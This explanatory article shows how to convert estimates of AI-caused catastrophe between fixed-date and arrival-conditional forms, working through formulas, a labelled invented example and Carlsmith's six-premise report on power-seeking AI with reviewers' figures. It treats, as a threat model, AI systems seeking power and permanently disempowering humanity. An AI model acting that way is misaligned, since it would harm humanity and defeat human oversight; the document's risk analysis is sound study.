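# Converting AI catastrophe probabilities between fixed dates and the arrival of transformative AI

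## Two ways of stating the risk and the formula that links them

Researchers, company heads and professional forecasters often estimate the probability that artificial intelligence (AI) will cause a catastrophe, usually meaning human extinction or some other permanent ruin of humanity's prospects. The slang for such an estimate is p(doom). Some estimates cover the period up to a fixed date, such as 2070 or 2100, while others are conditional on AI first reaching some level of ability and leave the date open. Newspapers and literature reviews print the two kinds side by side. To convert between them, a reader has to know when the forecaster expects advanced AI, how dangerous it would be for each possible arrival date, and how long after its arrival the catastrophe would come.

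In a September 2026 post, Evan Hubinger, who heads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing all humans at ">10% within the next decade". Shendruk (2026) quotes the post in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, and McGreevy (2026), in *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'*, reports that Hubinger was responding to a former employee who had resigned and accused the company of recklessness. In a 2020 interview with 80,000 Hours, *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*, the philosopher Toby Ord said he thought that if humanity creates something more intelligent than itself, it has an 80% chance of staying in charge of its future, which leaves a 20% chance of catastrophe.

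Ord was less alarmed than Hubinger, even though Ord's 20% is higher than Hubinger's 10%. The 20% applies only if AI of that kind appears this century, which Ord thought about 50% likely, so Ord's overall risk for the rest of the century was about 10%. Hubinger expects roughly the same risk within ten years.

Hubinger's number is a calendar-window estimate, the probability that a catastrophe happens by a fixed date, whether or not advanced AI arrives. Ord's 20% is an arrival-conditional estimate, the probability of a catastrophe if advanced AI arrives. Estimates of this kind may assume arrival at any time or by a stated year. Arrival is the date when AI first meets a stated capability threshold, which differs between authors. Ord's threshold is AI more intelligent than humanity. Others use artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can cheaply replace human labour, or transformative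 AI, which changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did.

The arrival-relative window is a hybrid that counts years from arrival, as in "within ten years of arrival". It is easy to mistake for a calendar window because it includes a number of years. But if arrival comes in 2034, a ten-year window ends in 2044, eight years after Hubinger's decade ends, and if arrival never comes, the window never starts. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) cites a 2014 survey of experts with two such windows. The median respondent gave a 10% chance of superintelligence within two years of human-level machine intelligence and a 75% chance within thirty.

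Many estimates are published without specifying which of these forms they take. Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, reports probabilities of doom of around 20% from the entrepreneur Elon Musk, 10–25% from Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and 10–20% from the neural-network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, with no date or condition on any of them. The same article has a chart of experts' estimates of catastrophic harm from AI between 2025 and 2030, the highest of which is 21.5%. This is close to Musk's number, but the two aren't comparable because the chart covers only five years and "catastrophic harm" includes less severe outcomes than doom. Scribner also points out that some people use "doom" to mean extinction, while others use it to mean the collapse of civilisation or loss of control.

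The time window can also change when an estimate is repeated. Shendruk quotes Hubinger's "decade" correctly but a few lines later gives it as "by 2030", which cuts the window by more than half. Ord and the interviewers at 80,000 Hours switch between "the next 100 years" and "this century", which end twenty years apart.

Shendruk has a more basic complaint, that a p(doom) is just a hunch expressed as a percentage and that no calculation can help without evidence to put into it. Hinton, quoted by Scribner, says much the same. They are right that arithmetic adds no evidence, but converting the estimates is still useful. A person's estimates of timing and danger can contradict their estimate of the risk by 2070, and nobody will notice until someone does the multiplication. And while Hubinger's and Ord's numbers are in different forms, nobody can tell whether they disagree about how dangerous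 AI is or only about how soon it will come.

### Building the formula

Even if we knew the year t in which AI would cross the threshold, we would still not know whether catastrophe would follow. Let r(t) be the probability that arrival in year t eventually leads to catastrophe. The function r, taken across all possible arrival years, is the conditional risk curve.

The curve may rise or fall with the arrival date. Later arrival may leave more time for safety research, or it may come in a more hostile world. McAleese gives an explicit curve for superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than the best human minds in practically every field. It starts at 50% for arrival in 2022 and falls by about one percentage point for each further year of research. That line gives 32% for arrival in 2040 and 2% for arrival in 2070, though McAleese does not calculate these values. McAleese calls the inputs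 very uncertain and the straight line a guess. Still, anyone who believes in a similar curve needs to give an arrival date with any figure for "risk given AGI".

A question with a deadline depends on when a catastrophe happens as well as whether it eventually does. The lag is the time between arrival and the catastrophe it leads to. G(s | t) is the share of catastrophes resulting from arrival in year t that happen within s years of arrival. It rises from around zero towards one as s grows. G depends on t because the lag may vary with the date of arrival. For example, AI that arrives when robots and automated factories are widespread could cause a catastrophe faster than AI that arrives before them. If the deadline is year T, then T − t years are left after arrival, and the probability that arrival in year t has produced a catastrophe by the deadline is r(t) × G(T − t | t).

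How long the lag is depends a good deal on definitions. Ord counted the moment at which humanity loses control of its future, and told 80,000 Hours that an AI which had gone badly wrong might not want to kill everyone at all. Someone who counts only extinction could believe the same story and have a much longer lag, or no catastrophe to date. The threshold matters as well. Suppose that only superintelligence is dangerous, but that a forecaster counts from human-level machine intelligence, which the 2014 survey took to be a machine able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical human. By that survey's median answers there was only a 10% chance that the dangerous systems would follow within two years, so the lag could easily run to decades. (Those answers are twelve years old, and few people would now allow that much time.)

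Because nobody knows the year of arrival, the formula also needs a timeline distribution f(t), the probability assigned to each possible arrival date. The area under f from year 0 (today) to year T is the probability of arrival by T. If the forecaster thinks AI might never cross the threshold, the total area is less than 1, and the shortfall is the probability of "never". Weighting the risk for each arrival year by f(t) and adding up the years to the deadline gives the probability that a catastrophe follows arrival and happens by the deadline.

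One piece is left. AI below the threshold might cause a catastrophe too, say by helping someone to build a pathogen. The higher the threshold, the more danger lies beneath it. Adding that piece gives the full formula:

P(catastrophe by T) = ∫₀ᵀ f(t) r(t) G(T−t | t) dt + P(catastrophe by T without prior arrival)

The left-hand side is the calendar-window estimate. The arrival-conditional estimate uses some of the same ingredients, but leaves out the lag and divides by the probability of the condition:

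P(catastrophe ever | arrival by T) = ∫₀ᵀ f(t) r(t) dt ÷ ∫₀ᵀ f(t) dt

Replacing T with infinity in both integrals gives the risk conditional on arrival at any time. Putting G(s | t) back into the upper integral gives the risk within s years after arrival.

Ord's 50% × 20% = 10% is a highly simplified case of the first formula. It uses one value of r for the whole century, sets G to 1, so that every catastrophe happens before the deadline, and sets the last term to zero. Setting G to 1 is fairly reasonable because Ord counts loss of control, which might come soon after arrival. Joe Carlsmith's estimate for 2070 also multiplies a probability of arrival by conditional risks, but with more steps.

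The timeline distribution must account for competing risks, which are earlier events that prevent the forecast event from ever happening. For example, a nuclear war in 2035 that permanently ended AI research would prevent arrival in 2045. If a forecaster assumes that nothing else will go wrong, the resulting f is too large for the formula. *Existential Risk Modelling with Continuous-Time Markov Chains* distinguishes an "independent" probability, which considers one catastrophe alone, from a "dependent" one, which allows for all the others and so requires a full description of everything that might come first. The formula needs a dependent probability. Ord put total existential risk for the century at one in six, with AI accounting for ten percentage points. That leaves less than seven points for all other existential catastrophes, so the correction is modest on his numbers. Lesser disasters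 that only delay AI could change f by more.

### An invented example

This example uses made-up, round figures so that each step is easy to check. A forecaster gives transformative AI a 40% chance of arriving by 2040, 30% in 2041–2070, 15% in 2071–2100, 10% later and 5% never. The forecaster thinks later arrival is safer, and puts the eventual risk of catastrophe at 20% if transformative AI arrives in the first period, 12% in the second and 8% after that. If a catastrophe does eventually follow, the chance that it happens by the end of 2070 is 90% for arrival in the first period and 60% for arrival in the second. The example assumes that AI below the transformative threshold causes no catastrophes.

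| Arrival | Probability of arrival | Eventual risk given arrival | Eventual catastrophe | Share that has happened by 2070 | Catastrophe by 2070 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By 2040 | 40% | 20% | 8.0% | 90% | 7.20% |
| 2041–2070 | 30% | 12% | 3.6% | 60% | 2.16% |
| 2071–2100 | 15% | 8% | 1.2% | 0% | 0% |
| After 2100 | 10% | 8% | 0.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Never | 5% | – | 0% | – | 0% |
| Total | 100% | | 13.6% | | 9.36% |

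This table gives four different probabilities, any of which a journalist could truthfully report as this person's p(doom). The probability of catastrophe by 2070 is 7.20% + 2.16%, or 9.4%. The probability of catastrophe given arrival by 2070 is (8.0% + 3.6%) ÷ 70%, or 16.6%, and given arrival at any time it is 13.6% ÷ 95%, or 14.3%. The unconditional probability that AI ever causes a catastrophe is 13.6%.

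The risk by 2070 is 9.4%. Multiplying the 16.6% risk given arrival by 2070 by the 70% chance of arrival by 2070 gives 11.6%, which is too high because it ignores the lag between arrival and catastrophe. The extra 2.2 points are catastrophes that follow an arrival before 2070 but happen after 2070. Of these, 1.44 points come from the second group, which has had less time since arrival. The error is largest when arrival tends to come late in the window.

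Dividing goes wrong in the same way. Someone who knows only the 9.4% and the 70% will get 13.4%, and may take it for the risk given arrival by 2070. It is really the probability that the catastrophe happens by 2070 given that arrival does, which carries the deadline twice. Even so, both shortcuts have their uses as bounds. So long as AI below the threshold causes nothing, multiplying gives a ceiling on the calendar-window estimate and dividing gives a floor under the arrival-conditional one, whatever the lag. Hubinger's number, for example, implies a risk of more than 20% given arrival by 2036 if the chance of arrival by then is 50%, and more than 12.5% if that chance is 80%. (Hubinger's post gives no such breakdown.)

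A second forecaster accepts the same risks and lags but gives arrival by 2040 a 20% chance instead of 40%, with 30% again for 2041–2070 and the rest later or never. The risk by 2070 falls by nearly two fifths, from 9.4% to 5.8%, while the risk given arrival by 2070 falls only slightly, from 16.6% to 15.2%. The two forecasters agree completely about how dangerous AI is, but anyone who saw only their risks by 2070 would conclude that they disagree.

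Careful writers also mix the two forms. McAleese's summary table of estimates of the probability that superintelligence causes an existential catastrophe lists 18% and 5% from two expert surveys, which both assume that human-level machine intelligence exists, and Ord's "10% in the 21st century", which doesn't. McAleese then adopts the 10% as reasonable, assuming that superintelligence has a high probability of arriving this century. Ord put the probability of arrival at about 50%, so his comparable estimate is 20%, which moves him from the middle of the table's range to the top.

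Even a factor of two is worth correcting, because the error from mixing the two forms runs in a known direction and does not shrink when someone averages more forecasts. It also grows as the window gets shorter. A 20% risk conditional on arrival could mean a 15% risk by 2030 or almost none, depending on the timeline. Ord might think the correction is not worth the trouble. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he remarks that 10% is not all that different from 2% in a field so dependent on judgement, and that much the same actions follow from either. That is a fair comment on how far to trust any one number, but it does not address an error that affects many forecasts in the same direction.

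### Survival, hazard and the constant-hazard rule

The formula needs many inputs. A standard rule from the statistics of lifetimes is quicker for a reader who has only "10% this century" and wants a figure for the next decade. *Survivorship curves and existential risk* (Sandberg, 2017), which began as a small internal paper at the Future of Humanity Institute, applies those statistics to humanity as a whole.

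The survival function S(t) is the probability that the catastrophe has not happened by time t. It starts at 1 and never rises. The hazard rate λ(t) is the probability per unit of time that the catastrophe happens at time t, given that it has not happened before then: λ(t) = −S′(t)/S(t). Because of this condition, the hazard can be high even when the unconditional probability is low. For example, few people born in 1920 will die in 2027 because few are still alive, but the hazard for each survivor is very high.

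If the hazard rate λ is constant, the probability of surviving to time t decays exponentially, as S(t) = e^(−λt). Sandberg derives this from a simple model in which disasters of varying size strike at random. If λ is instead the rate of disasters per year, and each has probability p of being large enough to kill everyone, the probability of survival is e^(−pλt), whatever the distribution of sizes.

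The conversion rule follows in two lines. Let p_n be the probability of catastrophe over n years, so that survival over n years is 1 − p_n. Under a constant hazard, survival over m years is the same number raised to the power m/n. Hence

p_m = 1 − (1 − p_n)^(m/n)

If the risk is 10% per century, the risk per decade is 1 − 0.9^(1/10), or 1.05%. This is slightly more than a tenth of 10% because each decade's risk applies only if no catastrophe happened in the earlier decades.

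Forecasters use the rule routinely. Samotsvety (2024), a forecasting group, took a 4% yearly chance of a major pandemic and got 1 − 0.96^10, or 33.5%, for ten years. The rule treats each year as independent, so the yearly chance should count only new pandemics. In the past century, Samotsvety found twelve years in which a pandemic killed more than 0.0118% of the world's population (a million people, at the population they projected for 2029), but the toll rose from below that threshold to above it only four times. Using twelve in a hundred instead of four would give 72% for the decade (a figure Samotsvety does not give), which would be wrong because the second year of a pandemic is not independent of the first. Samotsvety treated the constant rate as a starting point, then listed reasons why the coming decade might be better than average (lessons from COVID, better treatments) or worse (H5N1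 bird flu, people refusing restrictions).

Natural hazards are not perfectly constant either. Sandberg reports that extinction among natural species is roughly exponential, but that the hazard for foraminifera, a group of marine microorganisms, seems to double with age, from 0.08 per million years at an age of one million years to 0.17 at forty million. Errors of that size hardly affect the constant-hazard rule for pandemics or asteroids, but AI presents a different kind of problem.

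### State risk and transition risk

Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* distinguishes state risk from transition risk, also called step risk. State risk accumulates for as long as the world stays in a certain condition. Transition risk comes from moving from one condition to another, however long the move is delayed. As the EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* explains, an asteroid of a given size is more likely to hit the Earth by 2030 than by 2029 because there is one more year in which it could. Transition risk begins only when the transition does, and the total generally does not depend on how long the transition takes. The entry names AI as perhaps the clearest example of transition risk.

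*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a working paper by Bostrom (2026), illustrates both kinds of risk with one analogy. It says that developing superintelligence is more like risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition than like Russian roulette. The surgery represents the transition risk, and the condition represents the state risk, which accumulates while the patient waits and, for people now alive, includes ordinary death from age and disease.

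Sandberg translates the distinction into survival curves. A constant state risk makes the curve decay smoothly. A transition concentrates its hazard at one instant, as a Dirac delta function, and the curve drops to a fraction w of its height. With Ord's 20% risk, w is 0.8. (The area of the impulse is then −ln 0.8, or about 0.22, a detail missing from Sandberg's notation.) After the drop, the curve continues at the slope set by the remaining state risks. If nobody knows when the transition will come, the drop is spread over time, but its total size stays the same.

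The constant-hazard rule fails because the survival curve falls only to a fixed depth. The invented forecaster puts the risk at 9.4% by the end of 2070, 44 years after the end of 2026. The end of 2100 is 74 years after the same starting point, so the rule gives a risk of 1 − 0.9064^(74/44), or 15.2%, by then. That exceeds the forecaster's total risk from AI over all future time, which is 13.6%. The rule gives 32% by 2200 and approaches 100% over longer periods. The forecaster's actual survival curve levels off at 86.4%, because the danger ends once the world has come through the transition or turned out never to face it.

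The constant-hazard rule can do better inside the original window, though partly by luck. If Ord's 50% chance of arrival is spread evenly over eight decades, an assumption Ord did not make, each decade has a 6.25% chance of arrival. With a 20% chance of catastrophe given arrival, the chance of catastrophe is 1.25% per decade. The constant-hazard rule, applied to 10% over eighty years, gives 1.3% per decade. The two figures agree because an evenly spread arrival date spreads the spike in risk at arrival into a nearly steady hazard. Few people's timelines are that even. The invented forecaster puts 40 percentage points of arrival probability in the fourteen years to 2040 and 30 in the thirty years after that.

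The conversion is least reliable for short windows. At a constant hazard, Hubinger's 10% over a decade becomes a little over 4% by the end of 2030, the date Shendruk uses. But Hubinger's published estimate is compatible with expecting the dangerous systems in 2028 and a catastrophe shortly after, in which case the true figure for 2030 could be close to the full 10%, or with expecting them in 2033, in which case it could be close to zero.

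A delay also affects the two forms of estimate differently. If a transition moves from 2035 to 2045 and its danger is unchanged, the probability of catastrophe by 2040 falls to zero, but the eventual probability stays the same. Sandberg likewise notes that, from a sufficiently distant date, it does not matter when the drop in survival probability occurred, provided that neither its size nor the hazard afterwards depends on the timing. In McAleese's model the size does depend on the timing, and a year's delay removes about one percentage point of AI risk. The delay also adds a year of natural state risk, which McAleese puts at 0.0001% by scaling down a risk of 1 in 10,000 per century. The constant-hazard rule is appropriate for that conversion, as is simple division, which gives nearly the same result for tiny probabilities.

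The case for treating AI as a transition risk rests on the claim that a successful transition ends the danger. McAleese argues that total risk would stop rising after superintelligence arrives, because either the catastrophe has occurred or an aligned superintelligence can prevent all later ones. That is plausible for an AI powerful enough to do this. It is much less plausible for a lower threshold such as AGI, after which the world might live for decades with many capable systems, more released every few months, and some chance of disaster each year. In that case, the arrival of AGI would begin a state risk. Some economists go further and model the hazard rate as depending on the level of technology at all times.

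The linking formula covers both cases, but in the second, its term r(t), the eventual risk given arrival at time t, stops being informative. Suppose arrival brings a constant hazard of 0.5% a year that never ends. The risk is then 4.9% within ten years of arrival and 39% within a hundred, but the eventual risk is 100% for every arrival date. Two people who both answer "100% given arrival" could therefore expect yearly hazards that differ tenfold. A forecaster who thinks of AI in this way can give a usable number only for the risk within a set period after arrival.

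## Carlsmith's estimate for 2070: removing the arrival premise

Most people who publish a p(doom) give only the total, so anyone converting it has to guess the timeline it assumes. Carlsmith (2021) published every factor in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report he wrote at Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that funds work on AI risk. Its calendar-window estimate for 2070 is the product of six probabilities, the first of which is the probability of arrival. Dividing the total by that probability removes most of the timeline's effect on the estimate.

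Carlsmith's threshold for arrival is an APS system, which has advanced capability, agentic planning and strategic awareness. Such a system outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that bring real power in today's world, such as scientific research, hacking or political strategy. It makes and carries out plans using a model of the world that represents the effects of gaining power over people with reasonable accuracy. The Go program AlphaGo makes plans but lacks strategic awareness because its model covers only the board. An APS system need not match humans at everything, so the threshold is lower than most definitions of AGI. Carlsmith deliberately set it low and warns that some systems above it might not be very threatening.

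### The six premises

Each premise assumes that the ones before it are true, and "by 2070" applies to all of them.

| Premise | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and financially feasible to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It is much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
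| 4. Some deployed APS systems do seek power in this way and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| 5. The power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounds the product to 5%. His doubt about premise 2 is mostly that collections of specialised systems might do valuable work without planning or strategic awareness. He gives premise 3 only 40% because a system only has to be safe in the situations it actually encounters, and because developers have reasons to avoid deploying a system they distrust. Premise 4 involves a disaster the size of six Hurricane Katrinas, while premise 5 involves the end of human control, and Carlsmith thinks the world might well respond effectively before the first led to the second.

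Carlsmith treats all these numbers as tentative. The total is about 0.1% with low-end values for the premises and about 40% with high-end values, and his central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood.

### What is left after dividing by 65%

Dividing 5.1% by 65% gives 7.9%, which is also the product of the probabilities of the last five premises. This figure, which Carlsmith does not state, is the probability of a power-seeking catastrophe by 2070 in which all the premises hold, given that APS systems become feasible by 2070. The division does not support the broader claim of "an 8% risk if advanced AI arrives".

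The condition is only that somebody could afford to build APS systems. Suppose that they become feasible in 2050 but specialised systems do all the work more cheaply, so nobody builds them. That world counts towards the 65% but contributes no catastrophes. If "arrival" means that such systems are in use, the risk given arrival is therefore higher than 8%. Carlsmith gives no probability of deployment, but a rough substitute is the 52% probability that APS systems are feasible and there are strong incentives to build them. The risk given both is 9.9%.

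The 8% also covers only catastrophes that happen by 2070. If APS systems became feasible in 2066 and disempowered humanity in 2075, that would count as an arrival without a catastrophe. The 8% is therefore a lower bound on the eventual risk given arrival by 2070. The gap between the two depends on the time from arrival to catastrophe, which Carlsmith does not estimate. For example, suppose that the possible arrival dates are spread evenly across the fifty years to 2070, that every date carries the same eventual risk, and that any catastrophe comes fifteen years after arrival. Only 70% of the arrival dates would then leave enough time for a catastrophe by 2070, and the eventual risk would be 7.9% ÷ 0.7, or 11.3%.

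Carlsmith makes the same point when he says that later dates, or conditioning on the development of sufficiently advanced systems, would raise his numbers. His argument does not depend on 2070, which he chose because he and many of his readers could expect to live to see whether he was right.

Carlsmith would also add a percentage point or two to the 5% for power-seeking catastrophes that don't fit all six premises. Dividing this larger total by 65% gives 9–11%, but the division is no longer sound because one of his examples, power-seeking by systems that fall short of APS, could happen even if APS systems never became feasible. Such catastrophes belong in the formula's separate term for catastrophe without prior arrival and have to be subtracted before dividing.

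Even the 7.9% quotient is not precise to a tenth of a percentage point. In an appendix, Carlsmith restates the argument with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%. Their product is again about 5%, but the last two multiply to 7.0%.

### Lifland and the other reviewers

Open Philanthropy asked outside readers to review the report and give their own probabilities. The forecaster Eli Lifland answered 65%, 90%, 75%, 90%, 80% and 95%, which multiply to 30%. Dividing by the first, the probability of arrival, gives 46%. Carlsmith also gives arrival 65%, so none of the nearly sixfold difference between their totals comes from timing. Most of it comes from premises 3 and 5, where Lifland's probabilities are about twice as high.

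Lifland thought the list of premises led people to underestimate the risk, because it focuses readers on whether a particular system will disempower humanity, when safety requires that no actor deploys such a system. Carlsmith agreed that reaching such a world was important but thought that a broader focus on good outcomes would bring in too many other issues, such as human misuse of AI. The disagreement also affects the conversion. If the danger lasts for as long as new actors can build APS systems, arrival begins a state risk, and an estimate that stops at 2070 may leave out much of it.

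Lifland also put the risk of any existential catastrophe involving AI at 35–40%. This figure can't simply be divided by 65%, for the same reason that Carlsmith's extra point or two can't be.

The table shows ten of the twelve public reviews, with Carlsmith's own figures for comparison. The reviewers supplied the first two columns of numbers, and the last column is the second divided by the first.

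| Reviewer | APS systems feasible by 2070 | Catastrophe by 2070 | Catastrophe by 2070, given feasibility by 2070 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nate Soares | 85% | over 77% | over 90% |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 77% | 65% | 84% |
| Eli Lifland | 65% | 30% | 46% |
| David Wallace | 10% | 2% | 20% |
| Ben Levinstein | 75% | 12% | 16% |
| Neel Nanda | 65% | 9% | 14% |
| Carlsmith | 65% | 5.1% | 8% |
| Christian Tarsney | 55% | 3.5% | 6% |
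| Anonymous software engineer | 90% | 2% | 2% |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | 25% | 0.5% | 2% |
| Ben Garfinkel | 30% | 0.4% | 1% |

Wallace, a philosopher, and the anonymous engineer both put the risk by 2070 at 2%. Wallace thinks APS systems probably won't be feasible by then but would be quite dangerous if they were. The engineer is nearly sure they will be feasible and expects society to catch the problems early. Wallace's estimate of the risk given arrival is more than twice Carlsmith's, although his estimate of the risk by 2070 is less than half of Carlsmith's.

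Wallace is an exception, though. If all ten reviewers had used Carlsmith's 65% for arrival, the lowest estimate would rise from 0.4% to 0.9% and the highest would fall from 77% to 59%. The highest would then be 68 times the lowest, down from 190 times. The variance of the logarithms is a fairer measure of spread because it uses every reviewer's answers, not only the two extremes. The logarithm of a reviewer's total is the logarithm of the arrival premise plus the logarithm of the other premises' product, so the variance can be split between the two. About 23% of it is attributable to the arrival premise and 77% to the other premises.

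These shares leave out the two most sceptical reviewers. One, a philosopher, gave premise 3 a probability of 0.1% and reached a total of 0.00002%. Including that review cuts the share for timing from 23% to about 1%. The other gave only bounds, over 99% for arrival and under 0.001% for catastrophe. The 23% is therefore a rough description of ten people, but no reasonable choice of reviewers makes timing the main source of disagreement.

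In Kokotajlo's row, the six probabilities multiply to 44%, but his overall estimate is 65%. He worried about the "multiple-stage fallacy", in which someone splits a conclusion into many steps, hesitates to give any step a very high probability, and so gets a total that is too low. A catastrophe might also happen even if one of the premises is false. Dividing his overall estimate by his 77% for the arrival premise gives 84%, while multiplying his probabilities for the last five premises gives 57%. The conversion doesn't show which figure better represents his view of the danger.

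Good Judgment, a forecasting company, later put the same premises to superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. By May 2023 their median was 80% for feasibility by 2070 and 1% for catastrophe by 2070, which gives a quotient of 1.25%. They were more confident than Carlsmith that APS systems would arrive and still put the total at a fifth of his. (Their median answers to the six premises multiply to only 0.2%, because a product of medians need not equal the median of the products. It is safer to divide one person's answers than a group's.)

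### Ord's one in ten

In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, Toby Ord puts the risk from AI at 10% over the next hundred years, or until about 2120. Carlsmith's 5% covers about half that time. At a constant hazard, 10% over a hundred years is equivalent to 5.1% over fifty, which matches Carlsmith's total to the first decimal place, so the two estimates appear to agree.

Ord's and Carlsmith's estimates no longer agree once the arrival probabilities are removed. Ord's 10% combines a 50% chance of arrival with a 20% risk given arrival, the figure he gave to 80,000 Hours. In the book, he bases the 50% on what experts as a whole believe, and by arrival he means AI agents that can outperform humans at nearly every task. Carlsmith thinks arrival is more likely, at 65% in half the time, but he puts the risk given arrival at only 8%.

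Part of this difference comes from the definitions. An AI that outperforms humans at almost everything is more formidable than one that only just qualifies as APS, and Ord's longer window includes more late catastrophes. The rest of the difference may be smaller than it looks. In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his total to more than 10%, which implies more than 15% given arrival if his 65% estimate for arrival was unchanged. Ord says that his own estimates could easily be wrong by a factor of three in either direction. If all of that error were in the risk given arrival, Ord's 20% could be anything from 7% to 60%, a range that includes both of Carlsmith's figures.

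### Replacing the 2021 timeline

Carlsmith invites readers with other forecasts to substitute their own number for the 65%, or to use a different milestone. His own number drew on evidence available in 2021. Ajeya Cotra, a colleague at Open Philanthropy, had built a model based on comparisons with the human brain and gave transformative AI more than a 65% chance by 2070. The median forecast on the prediction site Metaculus put the first AGI in 2038. Depending on the wording, experts surveyed in 2017 gave over 30% or over 50% to machines doing every task better and more cheaply than workers by 2066, but only 3% or 10% to labour being fully automated by then.

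Newer forecasts generally, but not always, put most of the probability much earlier. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May 2026 that defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional at 90% or more of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for at most five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. Assuming this happens, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065.

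Multiplying the conditional chances by 80% gives 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. Linear interpolation between 60% in 2065 and 80% in 2100 gives about 63% by 2070. This is close to Carlsmith's 65%, so five years of progress seem to have barely changed the estimate.

That impression is misleading, because the survey's threshold is much higher than his. A system must be good at every desk job, not just at some powerful set of tasks, and a majority of experts must agree that it is. The superforecasters who reviewed Carlsmith's report gave feasible APS systems an 80% chance by 2070 but AGI only 40%, which shows how much the threshold can matter. The survey's experts may also have underestimated the pace of progress. They expected that by the end of 2026 AI would complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that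 Anthropic's Mythos model had already reached 3.1 hours by 8 May.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group whose members include Kokotajlo and Lifland, expects much faster progress. Its main milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028.

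The group's next update, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), includes a simple three-input model that extrapolates coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a software engineer. Kokotajlo's median estimates are that uplift is now 2, that uplift minus one doubles every five months, and that the Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. Uplift minus one would then grow from 1 to 19 in 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which puts the Automated Coder in the spring of 2028. Another of the group's forecasters gives it a 60% chance of arriving by January 2030 and an 80% chance by January 2035. The full model's figures were 70% and nearly 90%, but the forecaster lowered them because they felt too confident.

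These forecasts assume that progress goes as fast as technically feasible. Anyone who expects governments to slow AI research should lower them before using them as an unconditional timeline. An Automated Coder is also narrower than a system that can do every desk job. It might well count as APS, since engineering is one of Carlsmith's examples of a task that brings power, but it would still need strategic awareness.

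Ord falls between the two groups. His 2026 distribution is for the arrival of AI that could take over the world if misaligned and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. The median is 2038, and the 80% interval runs from three to a hundred years away. In a July interview with Wiblin (2026), he said AGI could easily be more than a decade away. A log-normal curve through his median and the upper end of his interval gives about a 78% chance that such AI arrives by 2070.

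The next table replaces the 65% with these probabilities and keeps the other five premises fixed. None of the forecasters made this calculation.

| Arrival forecast | What arrives | Probability by 2070 | Total with Carlsmith's other premises | Total with Lifland's other premises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith, 2021 | Feasible APS systems | 65% | 5.1% | 30% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, median expert | AGI, as judged by most of the panel | about 63% | 5.0% | 29% |
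| Ord, 2026 | AI able to take over if misaligned | about 78% | 6.2% | 36% |
| *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, one forecaster | Automated Coder | at least 80% | at least 6.3% | at least 37% |
| Certain arrival | Feasible APS systems | 100% | 7.9% | 46% |

The last row is for anyone who thinks that the systems of 2026 already qualify as APS.

Within either column, the choice of timeline makes little difference to the total. The experts' 20% by 2039 and the AI Futures forecaster's 80% by January 2035 are so far apart that an estimate of the risk by 2040 would depend heavily on which was right. The forecasts differ much less for 2070, because even the slower forecasters expect arrival by then. The choice between Carlsmith's and Lifland's views of the danger changes the total nearly sixfold in every row.

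### Why the other premises would move as well

If arrival by 2070 were certain, Carlsmith's total would be multiplied by 1 ÷ 0.65, or 1.54, and rise from 5.1% to 7.9%. No change in timelines can raise it further while the other premises stay fixed, so his revision to more than 10% can't come from the arrival premise alone. He published no new values for the separate premises, but the product of the last five must have risen from 7.9% to more than 10%, and to more than 15% if arrival stayed at 65%.

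His view of AI timelines may still have contributed to the revision. The probabilities of the last five premises depend on when APS systems arrive as well as whether they do, so a change in timelines could alter those probabilities and thus change the overall estimate.

A system that becomes feasible in 2030 has forty years before the 2070 deadline to be deployed, do a trillion dollars of damage and escape control, while one that becomes feasible in 2065 has five. Premises 4 and 5 should therefore be more likely for the earlier system, even if both systems are equally dangerous in the long run.

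Earlier arrival also leaves less time to prepare. In explaining premise 3, Carlsmith says that fifty years is a long time in which to make progress on controlling what AI systems aim at. Arrival in 2030 would have given researchers nine years after the report. Premise 4 also depends on preparation, because Carlsmith's optimism there rests partly on the world seeing smaller failures first and responding to them.

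A made-up split of his estimate shows how much this could matter. It divides the 65% into a 30% chance of arrival by 2045 and a 35% chance in 2046–2070, with a risk of catastrophe by 2070 of 12% for early arrivals and 4.4% for late ones. The total is 3.6% + 1.5%, or 5.1%, as before. The curve fitted to Ord's 2026 timeline gives about 60% by 2045 and 18% in 2046–2070, which raises the total to 7.2% + 0.8%, or 8.0%. With the later premises fixed, the same timeline gave 6.2%, and even certain arrival gave only 7.9%. A timeline with 90% by 2045 and 5% afterwards would raise the total to 11%, enough to account for Carlsmith's revision even if he had not changed his mind about how dangerous arrival in any given year would be.

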